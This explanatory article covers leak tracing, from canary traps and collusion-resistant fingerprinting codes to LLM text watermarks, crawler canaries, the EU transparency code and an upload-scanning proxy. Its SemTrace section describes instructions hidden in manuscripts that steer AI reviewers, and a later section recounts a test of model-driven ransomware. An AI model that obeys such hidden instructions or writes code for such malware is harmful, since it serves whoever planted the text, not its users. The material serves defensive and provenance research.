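A firm that can't control how a model samples its words can still vary what each recipient's copy of a memo says, as in a canary trap. Anyone with a list of the versions can then trace a leak by comparing them with the leaked text, without a secret key or access to a detector.

Tom Clancy's 1987 novel *Patriot Games* popularized the term "canary trap". In the novel, Jack Ryan describes a secret paper with six versions of each summary paragraph and 96 numbered copies, each with its own mixture of versions. Ryan makes the paragraphs lurid so that a reporter will want to quote them word for word. He expects to identify the leaked copy from two or three quoted paragraphs.

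### Two paragraphs or three

Ryan is right about three paragraphs but not about two.

| Paragraphs quoted | Possible combinations | Copies per combination, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 216 | 0.4 |

Two paragraphs allow only 36 combinations, so some of the 96 copies must have the same versions of both. Three paragraphs allow 216 combinations, enough to give every copy its own if Ryan avoids repeats. If he assigned the versions at random, about 36% of the copies would have the same three paragraphs as at least one other copy.

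Ryan could avoid this with a simple rule. He mentions over a thousand possible permutations, which fits a paper with four such paragraphs (6⁴ = 1,296). He could number the versions of each paragraph from 0 to 5 and give every copy a different combination for the first three. To choose the version of the fourth, he would add the three numbers, divide by six and use the remainder. A copy with versions 2, 5 and 3 gets version 4, because 10 divided by 6 leaves 4. Any three of the paragraphs then determine the remaining one, so no two copies can share the same versions of three paragraphs.

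The office-closures memo has ten paragraphs and 1,000 recipients. To identify a copy from any two paragraphs, the firm needs 32 versions of each, because 31 versions give only 961 possible pairs (31²), while 32 give 1,024 (32²). It can assign the versions with a Reed–Solomon code, which represents each copy as a straight line and each paragraph as a point on that line. Two different lines cross at most once, so any two copies have the same version of at most one paragraph. If the firm accepts needing three paragraphs to identify a copy, 11 versions of each are enough.

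### Having a model write the versions

Ryan used a thesaurus program to swap synonyms. A language model can rewrite whole sentences and is much less likely to choose a synonym that doesn't fit.

To produce 32 versions of each of ten paragraphs, the model has to write 320 paragraphs of about 60 words, or roughly 26,000 tokens. This takes about seven seconds at the speed Gloaguen and colleagues measured for unmarked text. Most of the work is proofreading. At 240 words a minute, somebody could read the 320 paragraphs in 80 minutes, whereas 1,000 separately written memos would take about 42 hours. The proofreader should also check that the paragraphs fit together in any combination, and that versions of the same paragraph differ in several words, so that one misquoted word doesn't turn one version into another.

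*PostMark* (2024) describes another way to mark a finished text without access to the model's probabilities. It uses a secret table to pick words that suit the text's meaning, then rewrites the text to include them. A firm could perhaps give each recipient a separate table, but it would then have to proofread 1,000 complete memos again.

### Wording, true details and false details

The firm can vary three things, and each has a different cost for honest readers.

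| What differs | Example | What the leaker has to repeat | Cost to honest readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The Leeds office will close" or "We will shut the Leeds office" | The exact words | Usually none, unless the change affects the meaning |
| True details | One copy gives the number of desks in Leeds, another the year the office opened | The detail, in any words | Each reader misses something that others know |
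| False details | Each copy gives a different closing date | The detail, in any words | Somebody may act on it |

Even a small change of wording can make employees different promises, as when one copy says that staff "may" receive relocation pay and another says that they "will". The firm should keep sentences about rights, dates and money the same in every copy and let the model vary the rest. It can also include all the essential facts in every copy and vary only the background details.

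A false detail is harder to choose, because it has to interest a leaker without misleading anyone else. A closing date would interest a journalist because people will plan around it, but for the same reason a false one could mislead them. The risk is smaller if only the suspect sees it. In 2019, Coleen Rooney posted invented stories on Instagram that only one follower's account could see, and the details then appeared in the press.

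Reference works often contain harmless false details. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) gives the example of a trap street, which a mapmaker misplaces or misnames so that the same error on another map reveals copying.

Alberta's election authority uses a similar method for voter lists. According to a CBC News report quoted in *Elections Alberta Investigating Provincial Elector List Published by Separatist Activists*, a court heard that every list the authority issues contains some invented names that appear on no other list. Investigators traced the contents of a searchable online database to the copy issued to the Republican Party of Alberta. Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) names the Centurion Project as having used this copy without authorisation. The invented names do little harm to a party that uses its list honestly, though it might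 send a few leaflets to people who don't exist.

### Reading true details back from an AI's review

The SemTrace method, which Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026, uses only true details, which an instruction hidden in the manuscript asks the AI reviewer to mention. These facts must not influence the reviewer's verdict, and they should rarely come up otherwise. The program finds them in four steps:

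1. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, proposes facts of 12 to 35 words, each with an exact quotation from the manuscript. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text supports another, checks each fact against the source.
2. The program removes duplicates and facts that might sway the review.
3. It generates eight reviews of the unmarked manuscript and counts how many mention each fact. If k reviews mention it, the estimated rate is (k + 1) / 10. The program prefers facts with a low rate.
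4. It selects 24 facts and arranges them in 12 pairs, avoiding pairs in which the selected fact implies the other.

The codeword, a string of six zeros and six ones, selects one fact from each pair. The instruction assigns four of the selected facts to the review's summary, four to the strengths and four to the weaknesses.

The detector reads the code by using another inference model to estimate, two sentences at a time, how strongly the review supports each fact. A position counts as 0 or 1 only if one fact has a probability of at least 52% and leads the other by more than 20 percentage points. If the review clearly supports both facts, the detector leaves the position blank. It needs at least eight readable positions, and its score is the number that match the codeword minus the number that don't.

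Zhang and colleagues generated reviews of marked and unmarked copies of papers from two machine-learning conferences.

| | ICML 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable positions, marked copies | 10.76 of 12 | 10.84 of 12 |
| Readable positions, unmarked copies | 1.46 of 12 | 1.26 of 12 |
| Readable positions that matched the codeword, marked copies | 100% | 99.45% |
| Marked copies detected with no false alarms | 100% | 98% |

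These results come from a small test. All the detection rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 marked reviews per conference, or ten papers with five reviews each. The same model proposed the facts and wrote all the reviews, which followed a fixed format. If an AI service removed hidden text or ignored such instructions, there would be little to detect.

The test also compared each review with only one known codeword, rather than with many recipients' codewords. Unmarked reviews rarely mentioned enough of the 24 facts to qualify for a score, so the detector could recognise most marked reviews from the number of facts alone. Nearly all readable positions matched the codeword, which is more relevant to tracing recipients.

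With 12 positions, there are only 924 codewords with six zeros and six ones, too few for the memo's 1,000 recipients. The detector can fill in one blank position by counting the zeros and ones, but if two are blank, two recipients may still match. A firm would therefore need a few more pairs.

### Serving every web crawler different facts

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, used false details to find out which programs collect web pages for AI chatbots. They created 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten details that changed from visitor to visitor. One program might read that Alice came from New York and liked ice cream, and another that she came from Los Angeles and liked pie. The server recorded the details each visitor received, identifying visitors by the name their software gave and the network they came from.

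After two months, Seiden and colleagues asked 22 chatbots about the people and companies. They counted a visitor as a chatbot's source only if the chatbot's answers included at least two of the details given to that visitor. They found sources for 18 chatbots. Ten of these repeated details that the server had given only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, and six repeated details given to programs that posed as ordinary web browsers. Kimi apparently used a long list of different browser names.

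In many cases, the details led to a search engine rather than the chatbot's own crawler. Similarly, a mark in the memo may lead to a recipient who didn't post the memo.

The details planted on the websites could also easily produce ambiguous matches. The random generator gave two visitors the name "John", and "Port" appeared inside "West Port". A chatbot could mention 2024 as the end of its training data when 2024 was also one of the planted numbers. Seiden and colleagues discarded such matches.

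They estimate the chance of a coincidental match at about one in 1,000 for one detail and one in a million for two. These odds are for one particular visitor. Each site had 592 visitors on average, so the chance that two invented details match the same visitor is about one in 1,700. Their smallest pool actually contained 4,761 values, which lowers the chance to about one in 38,000.

Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning the planted details both when the researchers took sites offline and when they used a file to ask crawlers to stay away. Chatbots may therefore keep repeating details from a leaked memo after it is removed from a website, which would also give the firm more time to discover the leak.

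Companies can test their AI suppliers in a similar way. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos put canary tokens in two million AI prompts. Dragos found three breaches at AI providers and cases where providers had ignored settings that forbid them to keep customers' data.

### When recipients compare copies

In the examples so far, each leaker had only one copy. Two recipients who compare their copies can see every place where the copies differ. If two political parties compared their voter lists, each invented name would stand out because it appears on only one list.

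Recipients who collude can also mix their copies. Suppose the firm gives each copy a serial number and encodes it at ten places in the memo, with one wording for 0 and another for 1. The holders of copies 417 (0110100001) and 418 (0110100010) see that their copies differ only in the last two places. If they choose the wording for 0 in both, the text carries the number 416, and if they choose the wording for 1, it carries 419, so either choice frames a colleague.

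Most research on this problem relies on the marking assumption, introduced by Dan Boneh and James Shaw in the 1990s. It states that colluders can change the mark only where their copies differ. Where all their copies agree, they don't know that there is a mark and leave it alone. If C is the set of their codewords, they can produce any word in

F(C) = {y : for every position i, some x in C has xᵢ = yᵢ}.

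Jiang, Wen and Cheng (2025), in *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting*, give a small example in which five users have the codewords 0110, 0100, 0011, 1001 and 0000. The first three users' codewords all start with 0 but include both 0 and 1 in every other position. By combining their copies, these users can produce any of the eight words that start with 0, including 0000, the fifth user's codeword. A code is frameproof if no group up to a given size can produce an outsider's codeword.

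Their own method is for images and sound, where colluders can average their copies. The average shows what share of the group had a 1 at each position, which helps identify them. Colluders with a text have to choose one wording or the other, so the firm doesn't get this information.

### Codes for two colluders, and for more

Random codewords work quite well against two colluders. Suppose the memo had 150 places with two possible wordings, and the firm tossed a coin for each place in each copy. An innocent recipient's copy would match the leaked text in about 75 places. The two colluders' copies would agree in about 75 places, which the colluders would leave unchanged, so both copies would match the leaked text there. In each of the other 75 places, the leaked text would match exactly one of the two copies. At least one colluder's copy would therefore match the leaked text in about 113 places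 or more.

If the firm accuses every recipient with at least 105 matches, it catches at least one of the two more than 99% of the time. The chance of accusing a given innocent recipient is below one in a million.

Three colluders can defeat this code by using the wording that only one of them has wherever their copies differ. All three copies agree in about a quarter of the places, and in the rest, one differs from the other two. Each colluder's copy therefore matches the leaked text in that first quarter and in a third of the remaining three quarters. The total is about half, the same as for an innocent recipient.

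Boneh and Shaw solved the problem with blocks. For three recipients and blocks of four places, the codewords are:

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1111 | 1111 |
| B | 0000 | 1111 |
| C | 0000 | 0000 |

The firm secretly shuffles the eight places before it marks the memo. A 1 in the first block can only come from A, and a 0 in the second can only come from C. To frame B, A and C would have to put zeros in all four places of the first block and ones in all four places of the second. Their copies differ at all eight places, so they can't tell which places belong to which block, and they have a 1 in 70 chance of guessing correctly. Longer blocks make success much less likely.

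With 1,000 recipients, this design would need 999 blocks. Boneh and Shaw therefore also built shorter codes that protect only against groups of a limited size. Gábor Tardos later shortened these codes to roughly the square root of their original length.

In a Tardos code, the firm secretly draws a probability p for each place, often close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. When the leaked text has a 1, each recipient with a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and everyone else loses √(p/(1 − p)) points. If p is 0.1, recipients with a 1 gain 3 points and the others lose a third of a point. An innocent recipient gains nothing on average, because 0.1 × 3 equals 0.9 × 1/3. But colluders who keep choosing the rarer wording, as the three above did, quickly collect points.

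Tardos's original length is

100 · c² · ln(1/ε),

where c is the largest number of colluders and ε is the highest acceptable chance of accusing a given innocent recipient. For two colluders and an ε of one in a million, this is 100 × 4 × 13.8, or about 5,500. Tardos rounds the logarithm up to 14, which gives 5,600 bits. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of accusing anyone innocent is then at most about 0.1%.

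### What fits into a 600-word memo

A 5,600-bit code would need more than nine choices for every word of the memo. Of the marks that don't change the wording, zero-width characters could hold the code, but colluders could delete them all without comparing copies.

The original proof used a very cautious threshold. A recipient is accused only if their total exceeds 560 points, although an innocent recipient's total has a standard deviation of at most 75. Thijs Laarhoven and Benne de Weger later shortened the code to about 4.9% of its original length for large groups of colluders. At the same percentage, the code for two colluders would have about 280 bits, or nearly one choice for every two words.

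Even the 150 coin tosses don't fit, because the memo has only about 87 replaceable words by the earlier estimate. With a threshold of 61 matches, the firm would still catch at least one of two colluders about 98% of the time, but there would be about an 11% chance that at least one of the 998 innocent recipients also reached the threshold. Larger groups are much harder to trace, since catching a member of a group twice as large requires a code four times as long.

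The scheme with 32 versions of each paragraph does better if colluders copy whole paragraphs. Suppose two recipients combine their copies and post all ten paragraphs. At least five come from one of them. An innocent recipient's copy shares at most one paragraph with each colluder's copy, so it matches at most two paragraphs of the post. With three colluders, at least one colluder's copy matches four or more paragraphs, and an innocent recipient's matches at most three. In both cases the firm can identify a colluder with no risk of a false accusation.

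Any two paragraphs identify one copy. If two colluders post only two paragraphs, one from each of their copies, the copy identified will belong to an innocent recipient about 92% of the time. If the firm thinks two people may have worked together, it should accuse someone only if their copy matches at least three of the posted paragraphs.

Colluders may also violate the marking assumption. They can rewrite sentences that are the same in all their copies, mix wording within a paragraph, or delete every passage that differs. Some codes tolerate a limited share of deleted positions. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes one such code, but with "very large constants" in its length.

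### Tracing many users of one model

An AI vendor that wants to trace text to its customers must also account for a customer who asks the model for ten drafts and combines the best parts, whereas the recipient of a memo has only one copy. Cohen and colleagues point out that earlier proofs covered only the answer to a single prompt. They prove that their scheme still works when users choose each prompt after seeing the previous answers, and when several users combine their texts.

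The scheme uses a presence watermark with two keys for each bit of a user's identifier, one for 0 and one for 1. Distinguishing 1,000 users takes ten bits, so the vendor needs 20 keys instead of 1,000. For the 180 million monthly users ChatGPT reportedly had in 2024, it would need 28 bits and 56 keys. To protect against groups of users who compare copies, the scheme hides a codeword from a fingerprinting code instead of a plain identifier.

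The price is length. The scheme divides text into blocks, each with enough free choice of words to carry a presence watermark. Cohen and colleagues compare the blocks to balls thrown at random into L bins, one for each bit. To leave no bin empty, except with probability e^−λ, takes at most

L · (ln L + λ)

blocks. For ten bits and a failure chance of one in a million, this is 10 × (2.3 + 13.8), or 161 blocks. Even if 50 tokens were enough for each block, the text would have to be about ten times as long as the memo. A codeword that resists collusion would need more blocks still. The vendor can, however, detect from a single block that its model wrote the text.

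*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* describes a paradox in which watermarks that trace text accurately encourage users to alter it, which makes the watermarks less effective. The paper proposes a watermark that meets a formal standard of privacy for individual texts.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, calculate the least text that any scheme needs to trace one user acting alone. For watermarks that leave a model's average output unchanged, the length is approximately

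(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / h

tokens, where N is the number of users, h is the entropy per token (measured with natural logarithms) and δ/N is the highest acceptable chance of naming a given innocent user. For GPT-2, they measured an h of 3.81. With 1,000 users and a one-in-a-million chance for each innocent user, the formula gives only about four tokens.

If the model would write a particular text only once in a billion attempts, another user's key has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it. The detector therefore names the user whose key reproduces the text, but only if the text is improbable enough. It needs the model's exact probabilities and an unedited text, since a single changed word breaks the match. Li and colleagues leave open how much text a scheme needs if it has to survive editing.

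A real watermark needs considerably more text. Li and colleagues tested green lists on GPT-2 and found that about 28 tokens were enough to detect the watermark reliably, whatever the number of users. The detector needed 16 tokens to name the right user half the time with 256 users, and 61 tokens with 268 million. In a separate simulation with a much weaker mark and 4,096 users, the detector caught 99% of marked texts at a length of 1,400 but named the right user for only 28%.

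## How an AI vendor checks a text for the identifier

Suppose the firm had Claude write the office-closures memo, and the recipient of copy 417 pastes it into ChatGPT for a summary. Two AI vendors have handled the text, and they can check it for different things.

Anthropic, whose model wrote the memo, holds the key to the watermark in the memo's word choices. But Anthropic doesn't see what people paste into ChatGPT, so it can check the memo only if somebody sends it a copy. OpenAI receives the upload and could scan it before passing it to its model. OpenAI can't read Anthropic's watermark without the key, but it could read an identifier that the firm had hidden in the memo's characters if the firm had given OpenAI a list of tags or a public key.

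EU law has pushed vendors into offering the first kind of check. The best-documented example of the second kind is a prototype that Raz and colleagues built and tested.

### Scanning an upload before the model reads it

The filter can run in the vendor's own service or on a company's proxy. Raz and colleagues built the proxy version and placed it in front of a language model on their own network. For each request, the filter does the following:

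1. It extracts the text and separates the document from any instructions around it, such as "Summarise this memo".
2. It runs three decoders for character marks, one each for look-alike spaces, zero-width characters and Cyrillic letters.
3. It checks every payload that a decoder returns. It looks up a tag in the registry, or tests a signature against the registered public keys.
4. It removes the character marks it has found and searches the cleaned text again, up to a set number of layers.
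5. It runs the GPT-2 decoder on the cleaned text, in case the document is a generated decoy, and checks that result too.
6. If a payload is valid, it blocks the request or sends an alert.

The GPT-2 decoder runs last because a single Cyrillic letter left in the text would disrupt decoding. The filter works without a list of decoy documents or any analysis of the text's meaning.

The filter first has to find where the document begins, which can be difficult. Instructions in front of the memo don't affect the decoders for spaces and zero-width characters, which skip all other characters. But the decoder for Cyrillic letters reads every suitable letter from the start, so the words "Summarise this memo" would add bits in front of the payload. The GPT-2 decoder also has to begin at the decoy's first word. The prototype finds the document by looking for known markers around it, but someone who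 pastes three documents into a chat window may not leave any. The filter could try each paragraph as a possible beginning, but every attempt with the GPT-2 decoder would take more computing time.

If a request contains two marked documents that both use look-alike spaces, the decoder collects the spaces from both and stops after the first complete payload. That payload is enough to block the request, but the owner of the second document would not get an alert.

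### How long the check takes

Raz and colleagues timed the decoders on 100 marked texts for each combination of marks. The decoys in this test had zero-width characters and Cyrillic letters in addition to the generated wording.

| Marks in the document | Average, HMAC tag | Slowest, HMAC tag | Average, signature | Slowest, signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces, zero-width characters and Cyrillic letters | 0.54 ms | 0.58 ms | 0.69 ms | 0.82 ms |
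| Generated wording, zero-width characters and Cyrillic letters | 0.19 s | 0.32 s | 0.51 s | 0.78 s |

No user would notice a delay of less than a millisecond, but half a second is noticeable in a chat and adds up for a program that sends hundreds of requests in a row.

Raz and colleagues suggest stopping at the first valid payload, which they expect to bring the average delay below a millisecond. This saves time on documents whose character marks are intact, but nearly everything people upload to a public AI service is unmarked, and the filter can let an unmarked text through only after every decoder has failed. A vendor that wants to catch decoys by their wording would therefore slow down ordinary requests too, unless it stops decoding early when a text has an impossible length field.

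A vendor could also let the model start processing the document while the GPT-2 decoder is still running, and hold back the answer until the check is complete. The user would wait less, but the model would have processed the document before the check finished.

### What happens with unmarked text

Raz and colleagues ran all four decoders on each of 100 unmarked Wikipedia articles, once with a registry of ten million tags and once with 1,000 public keys. None of these 800 trials produced a false match.

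The calculated risk of a false match is tiny for signatures, as it is for tags. A random string has a probability of about 1,000 × 2^-128, or 2.9 × 10^-36, of passing as a valid signature for one of 1,000 public keys.

English encyclopedia articles are an easy test for the character decoders because they contain few unusual characters. Real uploads include Persian text with zero-width characters, Russian names, and chatbot answers with narrow no-break spaces. These would give the decoders more characters to decode, but their output would still have to match a tag or a signature, so false alarms should remain just as rare.

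A correct match can still lead to a wrong decision. Raz and colleagues propose marking real documents as well as decoys, and employees have good reasons to use real documents. A manager may paste the memo into an approved chatbot to translate it for a colleague. The filter would recognise the memo and block a legitimate request. A firm could avoid this by setting a separate response for each file, such as blocking decoys but only logging the memo.

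### A simulated ransomware attack

The ransomware that chose files by their names was Ransomware 3.0, an earlier prototype that Raz and colleagues used as part of a test of this proxy. It contains instructions in plain English instead of ready-made attack code. It prompts a model to write a short program for each stage of the attack, runs the program, and has the model correct it if it fails. The security company ESET publicly identified the prototype as PromptLock.

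The test ran on an isolated virtual machine with 288 files. Ten looked sensitive, and two were canaries with names chosen to attract a thief. The malware used the open model GPT-OSS 20B, and all its requests passed through the proxy. The test ran three times, once with no filter, once with character marks in existing documents, and once with generated decoys.

| Stage of the attack | No filter | Character marks | Generated decoys |
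|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the machine | 23 s | 15 s | 60 s |
| List the files | 8 s | 8 s | 20 s |
| Choose ten files | 10 s | 32 s | 12 s |
| Send their contents to the model | 39 s | Blocked after 9 s | Blocked after 21 s |
| Decide how to attack | 2 s | Blocked | Blocked |
| Encrypt the files | 78 s | Not reached | Not reached |
| Write a ransom note | 15 s | Blocked | Blocked |

In both runs with the filter, the proxy recognised a canary in the first request that contained one. It then refused all further requests, and the malware failed without encrypting anything.

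The filter worked because the malware had to send the files to the model before it could decide what to do with them, and speed had little effect. In the run with decoys, the match came after 113 seconds, whereas the malware in the undefended run started encrypting after about 82. The run with decoys took longer because the model needed more attempts to write working programs in the early stages.

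### Why a real attack could turn out differently

The trial had only one run per condition, so it can't show how often the defence would work. The defence's success depends mainly on whether the malware picks a canary. If the malware had chosen ten of the 288 files at random, it would have had only about a 7% chance of picking at least one of the two canaries, so the attractive file names must have helped. Raz and colleagues suggest making 1–5% of all files canaries. At that density, a thief who took ten files at random would get at least one canary between 10% and 40% of the time.

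The malware also sent the files' text unaltered. All the marks on the decoy were intact, including the zero-width characters and Cyrillic letters, so the trial didn't test a case where only the wording could identify the decoy.

The biggest assumption is that the attacker's requests pass through a filter. The researchers controlled the network in the trial, but real malware could contact an AI service directly. Then only that service could run the check, and there would be no detection without the vendor's cooperation.

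The filter also doesn't cover models that attackers run themselves. Raz and colleagues argue that running a model would slow an attacker down, and that security software could detect a large model file or heavy use of the graphics processor on the victim's machine. This argument is reasonable for malware that does everything on that machine, but a thief who has already copied the files can analyse them on a different computer, where the victim's security software can't detect the activity. Anybody can download GPT-OSS 20B, the model used in the trial.

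The filter can therefore stop one AI service from processing a stolen document and alert the owner that somebody has it, but it can't prevent the theft.

### What the vendors' own watermarks contain

A vendor can check its own model's output much more easily, because it controls both the watermark and the detector. But current watermarks contain very little information.

Anthropic has watermarked Claude's output since August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. It uses its version of SynthID-Text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. In early December, Anthropic's help page listed 19 models with text watermarks, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or similar settings.

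Anthropic can use its key only to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. The watermark doesn't identify a user, organisation or chat, so the firm can't use it to trace the leak to copy 417.

Even that answer is ambiguous, because a translation by Claude also carries the watermark. Claude chooses every word in it. If an employee had written the memo without AI and a recipient had asked Claude to translate it into French before posting it, the French version would contain a watermark. The firm could not tell from the watermark whether Claude had worked on the original or only on the leaked version.

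OpenAI's system, textGrain, covers eligible output from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and users of its programming interface can opt in worldwide, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. A firm in Leeds, outside the EU, would therefore probably get unmarked text from ChatGPT and marked text from Claude.

Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector recognises about 80% of unedited 200-token passages, with a target of at most 1% false alarms. The 80% figure measures only whether the detector finds the watermark. OpenAI warns that a provenance signal alone doesn't show whether its tools generated or edited the content, or how much of it.

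It is less clear how much of Google's output carries SynthID-Text. Google's overview mentioned text watermarking only for the Gemini app and website. A developer of a small online game could not find a definite answer for the API and asked on Google's forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The developer needed to know because EU law requires the game's generated text to have a machine-readable mark, unless the model's provider has already added one.

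### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how vendors can meet their legal duty to mark AI output. The Commission says about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July.

Under the code, a watermark doesn't have to identify a customer. For files with metadata, the code encourages vendors to record the name of the AI system, the company behind it and the time. They should leave out information that is sensitive for privacy or business reasons, unless it is strictly necessary or a user asks for it.

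Vendors may also log their output to check later whether a text came from their system. A log could in principle identify a customer without a watermark, because the vendor could search for the memo and see which account received it. But the code limits such logs to the output itself and requires vendors to let users control what goes into them and how long it stays. An early draft would have required logging where necessary, though Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the final version makes it optional.

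If a watermark contains extra information, the code requires vendors to include it in the detection results. A vendor that put customer numbers into its watermark might therefore reveal them to anyone with access to the detector. However, the code encourages vendors to offer different levels of detail to different users, mainly to avoid confusing the public.

### Who may use the detectors

Vendors that sign the code must generally give the public free access to a detector. For text that isn't in a file format with metadata, however, a vendor may limit access to verified experts with a legitimate need, because watermarks in such text are less reliable and could mislead people. The code's examples of these experts include regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations. The restriction is meant to last only until better methods are available.

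Anthropic's private preview follows this pattern. OpenAI is also starting with researchers, and its public checking tool, described in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), covers images and audio. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people can't test for Claude's watermark because the preview is private, and that AI companies keep tight control of their detectors and keys. They do this partly for security because, according to the code, uncontrolled access to a detector may compromise the watermark.

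The code's list of those who should get access would include a newspaper that received the leaked memo, but it does not include the firm that wrote the memo.

Some of the code's other rules would help anyone who does get access:

- Users can download a signed result that contains a hash of the text, the time and the name of the detector. They can later prove which text they checked.
- The vendor must delete the submitted text immediately after the check and may not use it for other purposes, apart from narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse.
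- If a vendor replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise older watermarks. This matters for a memo that leaks years after the firm wrote it.

A verifier who doesn't know which model wrote a text would have to ask every vendor. The code requires its signatories to make this easier by 2 February 2027. They can agree on a common interface that forwards a query to the right detectors, mark the content with a publicly readable signpost that names the detector to use, run a shared detector, or use another solution that works comparably well.

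### Checking through a trusted third party

*CredID* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described a design for shared checking before the code appeared. In this design, an independent organisation gives vendors the values they use to make their watermarks.

When somebody uses a vendor's model, the vendor asks the third party for a seed, the starting value for the watermark's random choices. The request contains details such as the model's name, its version and the time, but not the user's prompt. The third party combines these details with a secret identifier for the vendor, hashes the result with a key and sends back the seed. The vendor uses the seed in its own watermarking method to mark the model's answer.

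To find out where a text came from, the third party sends it to the vendors with a table of possible seeds. Each vendor tests how well the text fits each seed and reports its confidence. The third party picks the best match and can treat the reports as votes if the result is unclear.

The advantage is that an accused vendor can't simply deny that its model wrote a text, because the third party knows which seed belongs to which vendor. The third party also never sees prompts or the model's internal probabilities.

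However, the vendors have to see the whole text of a leaked memo to test it. This hardly matters if the memo is already on a public forum, but if an administrator has found it in a folder that contractors can open, the check would send a confidential document to several more companies.

The vendors also receive a table that may include their competitors' seeds. A dishonest vendor might use a competitor's seed to make text appear to come from that competitor, at least if both use the same watermarking method. If they use different methods, the votes are weaker evidence, because a vendor can't detect a pattern that its own method doesn't produce.

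CredID identifies the vendor, so the firm would learn which company's model wrote the memo but not who leaked it. The scheme could include a customer number in the data used to generate the seed, but the table of seeds would grow with every customer. If each request had its own seed, a vendor with a million requests a day would add a million seeds a day, and the detector would have to test them all.

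### Revealing only part of an identifier

With most multi-bit watermarks, anyone who can read one part of the payload can read all of it. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design with separate keys for different parts. A moderator could check which company's model wrote a text, while only an authorised investigator could read the customer's number.

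Their method chooses each word in two stages. Suppose the memo reads "Employees can ask their manager for" and the model considers four words. The program first divides the vocabulary into fixed groups, here just two:

| Group | Words | Probability of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "help" (40%), "details" (25%) | 65% |
| 2 | "advice" (20%), "information" (15%) | 35% |

The public part of the payload influences the choice of group, and the private part influences the choice of word within it. For each value that a part of the payload can have, there is a separate secret key. The program takes the key for the actual value, combines it with the preceding words and calculates a random-looking number U between 0 and 1 for each group. It then selects the group with the highest value of

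U^(1/p),

where p is the group's probability. If U is 0.4 for group 1 and 0.9 for group 2, the results are about 0.24 and 0.74, so the program selects group 2. It repeats the procedure with a private key to choose between "advice" and "information". Averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps its original probability.

A verifier with the public keys can see that the word "advice" belongs to group 2. For each public key, it calculates U for each word's group and adds up −ln(1 − U) over the whole text. The average is 1 per word with a wrong key and higher with the right key, because the program tends to select groups with a large U. In the example, the score for "advice" is 2.3.

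The same verifier can't do this for the private part because it doesn't have the keys to calculate those numbers. Chen and colleagues prove that it can only guess. In their tests, a verifier with only the public keys read about 50% of the private bits correctly.

The vendor can shift capacity between the two parts. More groups make the public part easier to read but leave less choice within each group for the private part. Chen and colleagues found the best balance with 20 groups.

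This control reduces accuracy. The table shows bit accuracy for 200-token texts from Llama2-7B, an older open model. The best single-level version has no separate access levels.

| Payload | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| 24 bits | 98.1% | 92.5% |
| 36 bits | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| 48 bits | 91.9% | 83.3% |

Chen and colleagues don't report how often they recovered the whole payload. The detector reads two or three bits at a time, so errors tend to come in small groups. If these groups were independent, the detector would recover the whole 24-bit payload about three quarters of the time with one level and about a quarter of the time with two. It would recover the payload more often from an 800-token memo if the memo's wording were equally free to vary.

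Computing time is less of an obstacle. The watermark slows generation by about 4–5%, and the detector takes roughly ten microseconds per token, so it could check the memo in about eight milliseconds.

In this design the vendor can still read all the hidden information, because it needs all the keys to write the text. Selective disclosure therefore protects customers from other verifiers but not from the vendor.

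### What each verifier learns

The different checks expose different people's information.

| Verifier | What it sees of the document | What it can learn about the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor that scans uploads | The text that the user has sent anyway | Who uploaded it, and which organisation marked it |
| Company with its own proxy | Everything that employees send through it | Which employee or machine sent the document |
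| Anthropic, with its watermark detector | The text that somebody submits | Nothing about the customer for whom Claude wrote it |
| Third party and vendors in CredID | The text under investigation | Which vendor's model wrote it |
| Outsider with only the public keys in selective disclosure | The text it wants to check | Only the public part of the payload |

Raz and colleagues point out that an identifier reveals nothing about the content of a file. This is true of a tag, but the vendor can still see from a registry of tags how many documents an organisation has marked and when it added new ones. The vendor also learns that a particular user has a document belonging to a particular organisation, which could be sensitive in itself. If the user is a journalist or a lawyer, it may reveal whom they are working with.

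A text can sometimes be checked without being shared. Raz and colleagues suggest that a proxy for several organisations could decode the document locally and send only the recovered tag to a central service. That service would learn that somebody had handled a certain file, but not see its contents. Checking without sharing the text is harder when the watermark is in the word choices. The EU code encourages vendors to accept a processed version of a text that doesn't reveal its meaning, but a detector like the one for SynthID-Text needs the words in their original order.

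### Who decides about keys, alerts and liability

The EU code covers marks that AI vendors put into their own output, but it doesn't require vendors to look for marks that other organisations have put into uploaded documents. The study by Raz and colleagues doesn't cover key distribution, notification, privacy or the legal framework for cooperation, so vendors and organisations would have to settle these by contract.

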